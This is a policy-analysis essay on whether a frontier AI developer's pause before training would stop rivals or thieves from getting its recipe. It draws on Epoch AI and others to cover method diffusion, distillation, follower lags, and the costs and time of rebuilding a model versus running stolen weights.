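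Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is its multiyear lead in compute, not its lead of a few months in research. The same essay calls the American lead on AI "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights, copy algorithmic secrets or distil American models. These claims are compatible only if the lead that China could steal is the research lead. After such a theft, the United States would still have more chips and could run more copies of its models and more experiments, but its models would be little or no better than China's.

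Some possible thieves aren't short of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, between 10% and 15% of the world's working supply. The five developers with the most compute, all American, probably had less than half of that supply between them. If a recipe leaked from one of those five to another, the recipient could start training straight away. A criminal gang, by contrast, wouldn't have nearly enough compute for a frontier training run, so stopping before training protects very well against it.

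### A fixed level of danger gets cheaper to reach

If the worry is a group that wants one model good enough to help build a biological weapon, how far the thief trails the leader matters less than how much compute it takes to reach that level of ability. The compute needed to reach any given level falls over time.

Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. The training compute it needed fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. So away from the frontier, secret methods matter about as much as public ones, even though they have little visible effect on the best models' scores.

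But 15% is a low score. Nvidia made the winning model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left to imitate the original, and the compute figure doesn't include training the larger model. A thief who stole the method would also need a larger model to start from. Nobody has shown that the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls as quickly as the compute needed for a low score on a general test.

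*Certified Safe* recognises part of this problem. It notes that DeepMind's Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that a model with only 7 billion beat it by late 2023. It warns that better algorithms could bring many more models within the regulator's scope. Its proposal would let the regulator call in models below the 10²⁶ threshold if their design was unusual. No existing model had crossed that threshold when the proposal came out.

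The Horinger data centre could cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. This estimate uses an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumes that Horinger's chips run at 40% of their combined peak. With a stolen recipe that made training three times as efficient, the same five weeks would produce a model that used to need three times the threshold. Horinger is 14 times smaller than Colossus 2, but that would matter only if the dangerous model needed far more than 10²⁶ operations, which may well be true of the models that developers are now hesitating to train.

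### Stolen post-training methods and open-weight models

A thief can also skip the main training run by applying stolen post-training methods to a model whose weights are public. Training such models further is already routine. On the leaderboard that supplied most of Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 models are versions of 211 base models. Epoch AI says open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind the best in quality.

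Improvements in post-training can substitute for a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. That matches the developer's tenfold advantage in chips over the thief in the example above. But reasoning methods are now public, and makers of open-weight models use them, so a thief would gain only the improvements the developer had since made and kept secret.

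DeepSeek tested something close to this when it released R1. It applied large-scale reinforcement learning, the method that had made R1 strong, directly to an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 47% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on answers that R1 had written, it scored 73%.

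This result supports stopping before training, because a thief can't distil a model that doesn't exist and has to rely on the methods. But it comes from one experiment on mathematics, and a longer or better training run might have narrowed the gap.

The post-training part of a recipe is still the hardest part for a pause to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some insights might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, and a method that makes a public model much better at biology would be one of them. The developer tested its post-training methods on its earlier models. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier probably resembles those models more closely than the developer's unbuilt model does, so the methods may transfer to it with little change.

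## The view that the recipe would spread without theft

Post-training methods also reach the makers of open-weight models without theft. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's method for training reasoning models was secret. By the end of January 2025, anyone could read how to get a similar result. If AI methods normally spread this way, theft matters less than it seems to, because without it rivals would still learn the recipe, only later, from people they hire, published papers, gossip, finished products and their own experiments.

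### How methods leave a company

Toner told the Senate that researchers who change employers often take algorithmic secrets with them, sometimes to another country. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts at RAND's workshop said even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through a conversation at a party.

Economists call this kind of leakage a spillover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether spillovers let a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up with them. It describes researchers gossiping, researchers moving to smaller companies, and researchers at those companies working out a method from public information. It also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough shows the others that the thing can be done, so they put much more effort into doing it. (Roger Bannister ran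 the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later.)

The effect doesn't require any details to leak. Most research ideas fail, and a company with few chips can't try many of them at scale. Once it knows that one works, it can devote its whole research budget to that one.

Epoch AI's clearest example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture, the training tricks or the loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training). RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. Some of that gap probably comes from the missing details, and some from RoseTTAFold using about half as much compute.

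But Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A rival that learned a new method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders also copy from their followers, especially from those that publish their models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything they needed from the leaders.

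That last point is good evidence that much of a recipe stays inside the company that wrote it. It is weaker evidence that any single method does, because the experiments may be for adapting borrowed ideas to different chips and data.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, and that they did better with more training and more time to think. It did not say how the training worked, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users.

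DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, and the finished model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI dates the full version of o1 to 17 December 2024. R1 roughly matched it on mathematics, so by that measure DeepSeek was five weeks behind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

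DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper that explains the training. The first step was an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason purely by trial and error. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A program checks each one and gives it a reward, r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

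advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. Training this way raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 16% to 71%.

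R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand well-written examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, used the result to produce about 800,000 more examples, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also describes two approaches that didn't work, so readers could avoid repeating them. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code.

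The case fits the view that recipes spread by themselves, but it is not a clear example of copying. DeepSeek had published its formula for scoring answers in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working in this direction. The America First Policy Institute also suspects that DeepSeek used distillation. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, a rival with plenty of compute and the right staff needed very little beyond the knowledge that the method worked.

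The period before the release matters more for a developer that stops before training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The press had reported rumours about the project, under the names Q* and Strawberry, since November 2023. Yet no rival released a general reasoning model until OpenAI did, and then several followed within months. This suggests that a method spreads much faster through a working product than through rumours, although the rivals may already have been close to having their own models.

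### How far followers trail

Several organisations measure how long it takes followers to match a leading model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting the same exams. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, estimates both from the results, and looks for the earlier American model with the same ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested skill at breaking into computer systems, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

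| Followers | Time behind the leaders | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models on cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |

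The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI found that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on a public mathematics contest, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private software test. A developer can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

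In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's lead might have collapsed. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in users' votes. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about equal to Opus 4.8 and to GPT-5.5, which was then three months old, but behind two newer American models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. For a developer that pauses because its next model would be dangerous, the relevant lag is in the dangerous ability, and K3 seems to have trailed further on cyber tasks than in general use.

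These lags are the best evidence that the recipe would spread anyway and that theft only speeds this up. A capability that one company releases reaches its followers within roughly four to eight months, and there is no sign that the followers needed stolen documents. But a lag measures how soon followers match a result, which they may do with different methods or more compute. It also reflects every way that methods spread, including any undiscovered theft. And each of these measurements starts from a model that the leader trained and released. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

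### How soon a method loses its value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life as how long it stays "differentially valuable", meaning that it gives its holder something others lack. This advantage ends when a better method replaces the insight or somebody else finds it, whichever happens first. The method behind o1 lost its value as a secret because others found it, even though it was still widely used.

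In a recent Texas case, know-how became outdated because a better method came along. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, describes *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, which the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals decided on 15 September. CreateAI used to develop self-driving trucks, and its former chief executive founded Bot Auto to do the same. CreateAI accused Bot Auto of taking its methods for labelling road images, among other things.

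Those methods had been expensive to develop. CreateAI's trucks relied on several convolutional neural networks, an older design for processing images. To train them, people had to mark the objects and hazards in huge numbers of pictures. Bot Auto used a single transformer, which could learn much more from unlabelled data. The court accepted evidence that CreateAI's labelling conventions were of little use to such a system. A former CreateAI chief executive who now works for Bot Auto called the older material "intrinsically incompatible" with it, though he had an interest in the outcome.

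Brown notes that the ruling is limited. The court was only reviewing a judge's refusal to grant a temporary injunction, and it had other reasons for its decision, including doubts about whether some of the information was secret. It did not rule that outdated know-how loses legal protection.

A language model's recipe would probably lose value more slowly than CreateAI's labels did. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so a thief's existing system would be broadly compatible with the developer's. The recipe would lose most of its value quickly only if the field moved to a different design. Otherwise, its value would fall gradually as public methods caught up.

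A whole recipe can also stay valuable for longer than most of its parts. Suppose a recipe contains ten secret insights, and rivals find each one independently, with the same chance every month, after six months on average. They will have half of them after about four months, but the expected time until they have all ten is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or nearly 18 months, while a thief gets all ten on the first day. Rivals may find substitutes for the last few, but the argument that secrets would spread without theft is still much stronger for a single idea than for a complete recipe.

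### What outsiders learn from a released model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders can partly work out a model's new architecture from its benchmark results, answers and response times. They cite reasoning models as an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

Distillation gives outsiders much more than these clues do. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in late 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an open-weight Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever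 makes the stronger model.

Some companies do this on a far larger scale. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. The gains are bigger for narrow skills and smaller when the student model is small. On the AIME, a math competition, a version of R1 distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to do its own reinforcement learning.

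Toner says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mainly by supplying data, but can't copy a whole model. It doesn't pass on the recipe either. A distiller ends up with its own recipe, which uses another company's model as one input.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. According to AsiaOne, a US official said that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and design.

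Events in November 2026 give a rough idea of what happens when followers lose access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, answers from American models were saving Z.AI a noticeable amount of time. New American limits on renting chips abroad now threaten to delay the model further. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

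Moonshot switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI had accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which would reveal more about how a model works through a problem than its final answers do.

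### When there is no model to study

A developer that stops before training closes several of these channels for the new model, because nobody can query it, time its responses or train on its answers. Followers can still distil the developer's older models, but that only transfers what those models can already do. Existing measurements of lags don't cover models that were planned but never trained, so what follows is inference from how the channels work.

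The "four minute mile" effect should also be weaker, because there is no working product to prove that the new methods succeed, though announcing the pause could provide some of that proof. If a company says it stopped because its experiments point to a model that could help build biological weapons, rivals learn that its methods worked and roughly what they achieve. They would learn much the same from a government order blocking a training run. But rivals would find a forecast of what a model could do less convincing than a product they could test, and they wouldn't learn from it which methods to try. A developer could reveal less by giving no technical reason for the pause, although outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the pause was justified.

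A recipe can spread through hiring and gossip before the model is trained. The researchers who wrote the recipe still know it, and some may want to leave for a company that will let them train the model. So hiring, gossip and stolen files would probably account for a larger share of whatever leaks, even if less leaks overall.

This makes theft more valuable to the thief. Suppose that, in the example of the ten insights, rivals with no model to study take an average of 12 months to find each one, instead of six. They would then have half of the insights after about eight months and all of them after about 35. A thief who takes the complete recipe at the start of the pause would gain twice as much time as in the six-month case. The doubling is only illustrative, but any slowdown in the other channels would increase the time gained by theft.

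Epoch AI points out that keeping a finished model inside the company would also make it hard for followers to keep up through distillation. It would also hide most of what outsiders learn from using a product. But unlike a company that pauses before training, a company with an unreleased model has weights to steal and employees who have seen the model work.

The protection also depends on what other developers do. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta shows how easily a follower can replace one source with another. If one American company pauses and a competitor trains and releases a model of similar ability, followers can study and distil that model, and everyone will know that such a model is possible. The competitor may have used different methods, so some of the pausing company's recipe could remain secret, but that secrecy would no longer stop others from getting the dangerous ability.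 A pause by all the leading developers would keep followers from learning in these ways for longer, until someone outside the pause found enough of the methods and had the compute to use them.

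## What rebuilding costs compared with running stolen weights

A thief who takes the recipe during a pause gets the developer's research for nothing but still has to pay for training. How much the thief saves depends on how the developer's spending is split between working out the recipe and using it.

### How developers divide their research compute

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs, including post-training, of models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6%. The rest was exploratory spending on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI trained but never released.

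OpenAI has not published this split. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later reported on, so it includes projections for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be about 8%.

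Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's final training run. It thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives a cost of about $390 million, though the ranges allow for anything from $130 million to $1.2 billion. This one model therefore probably accounts for most of the $500 million.

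Denain and Wu wanted to know whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax and Z.AI went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Both also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each one took:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

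Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. They took this to be 15 to 35% for pretraining. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations at 25% utilisation, on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, takes about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

| Company | Research compute over 12 months | Share spent on final runs |
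|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.AI | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, since the total still includes the research behind those models.

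These are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is the better measure for a thief's budget because idle chips also cost money.

### What a thief with the recipe would pay

Denain and Wu infer that if exploration takes most of the money, a competitor who learns what works could get the same results for a fraction of the original cost. They had in mind companies that learn from publications, rumours and released models. A thief with the developer's notes and code would learn a lot more. A simple formula shows how large the fraction might be:

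cost = n × f × R + k × (1 − f) × R

- R is the developer's original research compute bill.
- f is the share of the bill that went on final training runs.
- n is the number of full-size attempts the thief needs.
- k is the share of the exploration that the thief has to repeat.

For OpenAI in 2024, R is $5 billion and f is about 0.1. If the thief's first attempt works and it repeats no exploration, it pays $0.5 billion. If it needs two attempts, perhaps because the documents leave something out, and repeats a quarter of the exploration, it pays about $2.1 billion, of which $1 billion is for the attempts and the rest is for exploration. A rival with no recipe has to repeat everything and pays the full $5 billion. A thief that repeated no exploration would need ten full-size attempts to spend that much.

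On these numbers, a developer that stops before training has already spent $4.5 billion on the part that a thief can copy. It has saved only the $0.5 billion for training, which the thief would still have to spend.

The value of k is a guess, but the spending figures allow a rough check. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on exploration for every dollar it spent on final runs, while Z.AI spent $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If exploration normally grows in line with final runs, Z.AI did about three-quarters as much of it as OpenAI would have, and MiniMax a bit over a third. Both companies could learn from the leaders, and MiniMax had also distilled Anthropic's Claude. A thief with complete notes should be able to skip more than either of them, so a quarter looks reasonable and might even be pessimistic. But the comparison covers only three companies and has wide error bars, and without the Hailuo models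 MiniMax looks just like Z.AI. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive.

### What a thief with the weights would pay

Someone who steals finished weights pays for no training at all and only needs hardware to run the model.

A stolen model with 3 trillion parameters, about the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, would take up 3 terabytes if each parameter were stored in one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 38 chips could barely hold the model, and 64 would leave room for the text it is processing. At Epoch AI's rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost between $0.8 million and $1.7 million a year. Renting them for only a month would cost about $90,000 at $2 an hour per chip.

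If a thief rents chips, the cloud company might notice what the thief is running. Buying chips costs more at first but is still cheap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so 64 of them would cost perhaps $2 million, plus the machines around them. OpenAI needed somewhere between 600 and 1,600 times as many chips to train GPT-4.5.

The table compares the cases, leaving out the cost of the theft itself.

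| What the thief has | Full-size attempts (n) | Exploration repeated (k) | Cost of getting the model | Cost of running one copy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recipe nor weights | 1 | All | $5 billion | about $1 million |
| Recipe, with some trouble | 2 | A quarter | $2.1 billion | about $1 million |
| Recipe, works first time | 1 | None | $0.5 billion | about $1 million |
| Finished weights | 0 | None | Nothing | about $1 million |

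Stealing the recipe saves the thief between half and nine-tenths of the original cost, but the thief still pays hundreds of times more than it would with the weights. A government could easily afford half a billion dollars, but that is too much for a terrorist group or almost any criminal gang. It would also have been too much for some AI companies. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's total expenses for the first nine months of 2025, including staff and marketing, at $314 million.

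The last column assumes one copy of the model. A single copy can serve many users at once, but using the model across an economy takes far more hardware. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Banerjee doubts that thieves could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a state like Russia has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. He thinks an unreleased model that was unusually good for its price might be an exception.

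The more a thief plans to use a model, the less it matters whether they steal the recipe or the weights. A government that plans to spend $2 billion a year on running a model won't be deterred by an extra $0.5 billion to train it. For a small group that wants to run one copy for a month, the training bill is more than 5,000 times the running cost. If a developer stops before training, the cost of training therefore protects most against thieves who plan to use the model little and least against heavy users such as states.

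### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

People often confuse the cost of a model's final training run with the cost of developing the model. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3. When it became famous in early 2025, much of the public took the reported $5.6 million cost of its final run to be the cost of building a model near the frontier.

According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under 2.8 million chip-hours in total and priced each hour at a hypothetical rent of $2, which comes to just under $5.6 million. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gets nearly the same number from other details in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and each trillion took about 180,000 chip-hours, so pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours and cost about $5.3 million. The later stages of training account for the difference.

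Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own account of the training run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's warning that the figure leaves out the company's earlier research and experiments.

In the formula, $5.6 million is f × R, the cost of one successful final run. If V3's final run took the same share of research spending as at the three companies above, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. It is fairer to compare the $5.6 million with the cost of GPT-4.5's final run, about $390 million, than with OpenAI's $5 billion. GPT-4.5's run cost about 70 times as much, partly because it was a much larger model, while the comparison with $5 billion gives a factor of about 900.

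SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. Neither the $1.6 billion nor the much smaller $5.6 million figure should be read as the cost of V3. The $1.6 billion covers servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. The servers also last for years.

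For a thief, though, the smaller number is the relevant one, because it is close to what someone with V3's full recipe would have paid to train the model if everything had worked the first time. That condition is hard to meet. DeepSeek published a lot of detail about V3, yet Interconnects judged that only three to five other laboratories had mastered the kind of engineering that kept the cost so low. V3's weights are also public, so anyone can work out the cost of running them instead. The model fits on 16 H800s, and renting all 16 costs about $280,000 a year.

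### What the formula gets wrong

The formula uses OpenAI's 2024 spending as the cost of a single model, but that $500 million covers every model OpenAI released over about a year. These include GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and the video generator Sora. A thief who wanted just one of them would pay only for that model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost roughly $22 million to $110 million with the settings in the example above. A dangerous model would more likely resemble the most expensive of these models, and in that case $500 million is only a little too high.

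Exploration has the same problem, and it matters more there. Some of the $4.5 billion went to ideas that OpenAI used in later models, and some to projects unrelated to language models. Suppose half of it had nothing to do with the model the thief wants. Then a rival without the recipe would pay $2.75 billion instead of $5 billion, and the recipe would cut the cost by a factor of 5.5 instead of 10.

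A rival without a stolen recipe would also rarely have to start from nothing. It can read papers, hire people and study released models, so its cost is below the figure in the table's top row, and stealing the recipe would save it less than the table shows. If nobody has trained the model yet, the rival has less to learn from, and its cost is closer to the full figure.

Other omissions raise the thief's costs. The formula counts only compute, but a thief also has to pay staff. In 2025 Z.AI spent about 39 cents on staff for every dollar of research compute, and MiniMax spent 34 cents. At Anthropic, staff and other costs were about $2.9 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for research compute, although Epoch AI could not separate staff from the other costs. If a thief spends 40 cents on staff for every dollar of compute, the cheapest rebuild costs $0.7 billion instead of $0.5 billion, before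 paying for raw data.

A thief may also have to pay more for chips. Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls triple computing costs for Chinese companies. That would raise the cost of the cheapest rebuild to $1.5 billion, and of the one with some trouble to $6.4 billion, more than OpenAI's original bill. The cost of running one copy of stolen weights would also triple, but only to about $3 million a year. Higher chip prices therefore protect a recipe much better than weights.

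Export controls may not keep chips out of reach. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $40,000 a chip, that is 75,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.5.

The biggest weakness of these figures is their age. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the year. About 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went on research and development in 2025. If that share hasn't changed, its research compute now costs about $24 billion a year. A thief who faced the same split as in 2024 would then pay $2.4 billion for a rebuild that worked first time, or about $10 billion for one that didn't. Nobody has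 published a split for 2026, and the growth of reinforcement learning could have changed it in either direction. But rebuilding a current model probably costs billions of dollars, while running one copy still costs in the low millions.

### How costs change during a long pause

A pause of a year or more gives prices time to fall, both for running a model with a given level of ability and for training one from scratch.

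Most of the evidence is about the cost of running a model rather than rebuilding one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

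That example is a 750-fold fall, much faster than the average, and other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that put the yearly fall at about 3-fold on one mathematics competition, 24-fold on another mathematics test, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold across different levels of performance.

These rates don't apply to a thief running stolen weights. Prices fall this fast largely because developers release smaller models that score as well as the old large ones, and the thief still has the old one. The thief's costs fall mainly with the price of compute. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI is falling six times faster than the price of compute, which implies that compute gets cheaper by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. Newer chips are also better suited to running models, but a thief has to buy them to benefit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in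 one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Rental prices for compute could also stop falling, since Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply.

The cost of training to a fixed level falls because compute gets cheaper and methods improve. Better methods brought a roughly threefold gain a year up to 2023. Combined with the 1.5-fold yearly gain from cheaper compute, that gives a fall of about 4.6-fold a year. Applying this rate to the thief's $0.5 billion would count some improvements twice, because the stolen recipe already includes methods that are ahead of public ones. When public methods catch up, the thief gains little from ideas it already has.

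As an invented example, suppose the stolen recipe is one year ahead of public methods, so a final run costs $500 million with the recipe and $1.5 billion without it. Suppose also that later public methods replace the ones in the recipe instead of adding to them. The table shows the cost of one final run that reaches the dangerous level.

| Time since the pause began | With the stolen recipe | With public methods only |
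|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| One year | $330 million | $330 million |
| Two years | $70 million | $70 million |

At the start, the recipe saves the thief $1 billion on the final training run alone. After a year it saves nothing, because everyone has equally good methods. After two years, the dangerous model costs $70 million to train, and many companies could afford to train it without stealing anything. A thief who could combine the recipe with later public methods would pay less than this and keep the advantage for longer.

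Meanwhile, staying at the frontier gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year, and chip prices fall much more slowly than that. A developer that resumes after two years would probably spend much more on its next model than it had planned to, even though the model it originally declined to train would by then cost others much less.

The threefold yearly gain comes from a period when the leading developers were racing each other and publishing more than they do now. If all of them paused and kept their research private, public methods would probably improve more slowly. If those methods improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the final run would still cost about $650 million with public methods after one year, and the stolen recipe would halve that cost.

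## How long rebuilding takes and what the documents leave out

A thief with $500 million and a complete recipe would still have to gather chips and data, get the code running, and then train the model for months. Nobody has published a schedule for rebuilding a model from stolen documents, but companies have revealed how long most of the steps took them.

### Chips and data

A government or a large company may already have enough chips and only need time to clear other work off them. Building a new data centre takes much longer. In one of the fastest known cases, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at its first Colossus site, in Memphis, in 122 days. But xAI could buy the chips openly and had an empty factory to put them in. A thief who has to smuggle chips would probably need longer.

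Ordinary web text is easy to get. FineWeb, a public collection released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. A 10-gigabit connection can download its 44 terabytes in about ten hours. The rest of a frontier data mixture is harder to replace because it includes licensed material, exercises that developers pay experts to write, and synthetic data from the developer's own models. No published figures show how long replacing it takes, so the calendar below assumes two weeks to three months. A thief who also copied the developer's data could skip most of this work.

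### Moving the code to different chips

A thief with the same Nvidia chips as the developer can run the stolen training code with few changes, but one with Huawei chips has to rewrite the parts that control the hardware.

AI agents have made rewriting code much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, with one copy writing each piece of code and at least two others checking it for mistakes. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version works in practice. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's coding tool was already running it on what appear to be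 millions of devices.

A training pipeline is probably much shorter than Bun, but it is harder to check. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could keep fixing the code until every test passed. Even so, Sumner lists 19 bugs that got through, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In training code, a bug like that might make the model slightly worse without crashing anything, and the thief could take weeks to notice. The developer's own tests would help, but different chips round numbers differently, so even a correct port would give slightly different results.

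DeepSeek's experience suggests that changing chips can take months. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. The model had been due in May, so it was already three months late, partly because of slow data labelling. Huawei had by then shown that large-scale training on Ascend chips was possible, using 8,192 of them to train a model with 135 billion parameters, but it had designed both the chips and the software.

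### From test runs to a usable model

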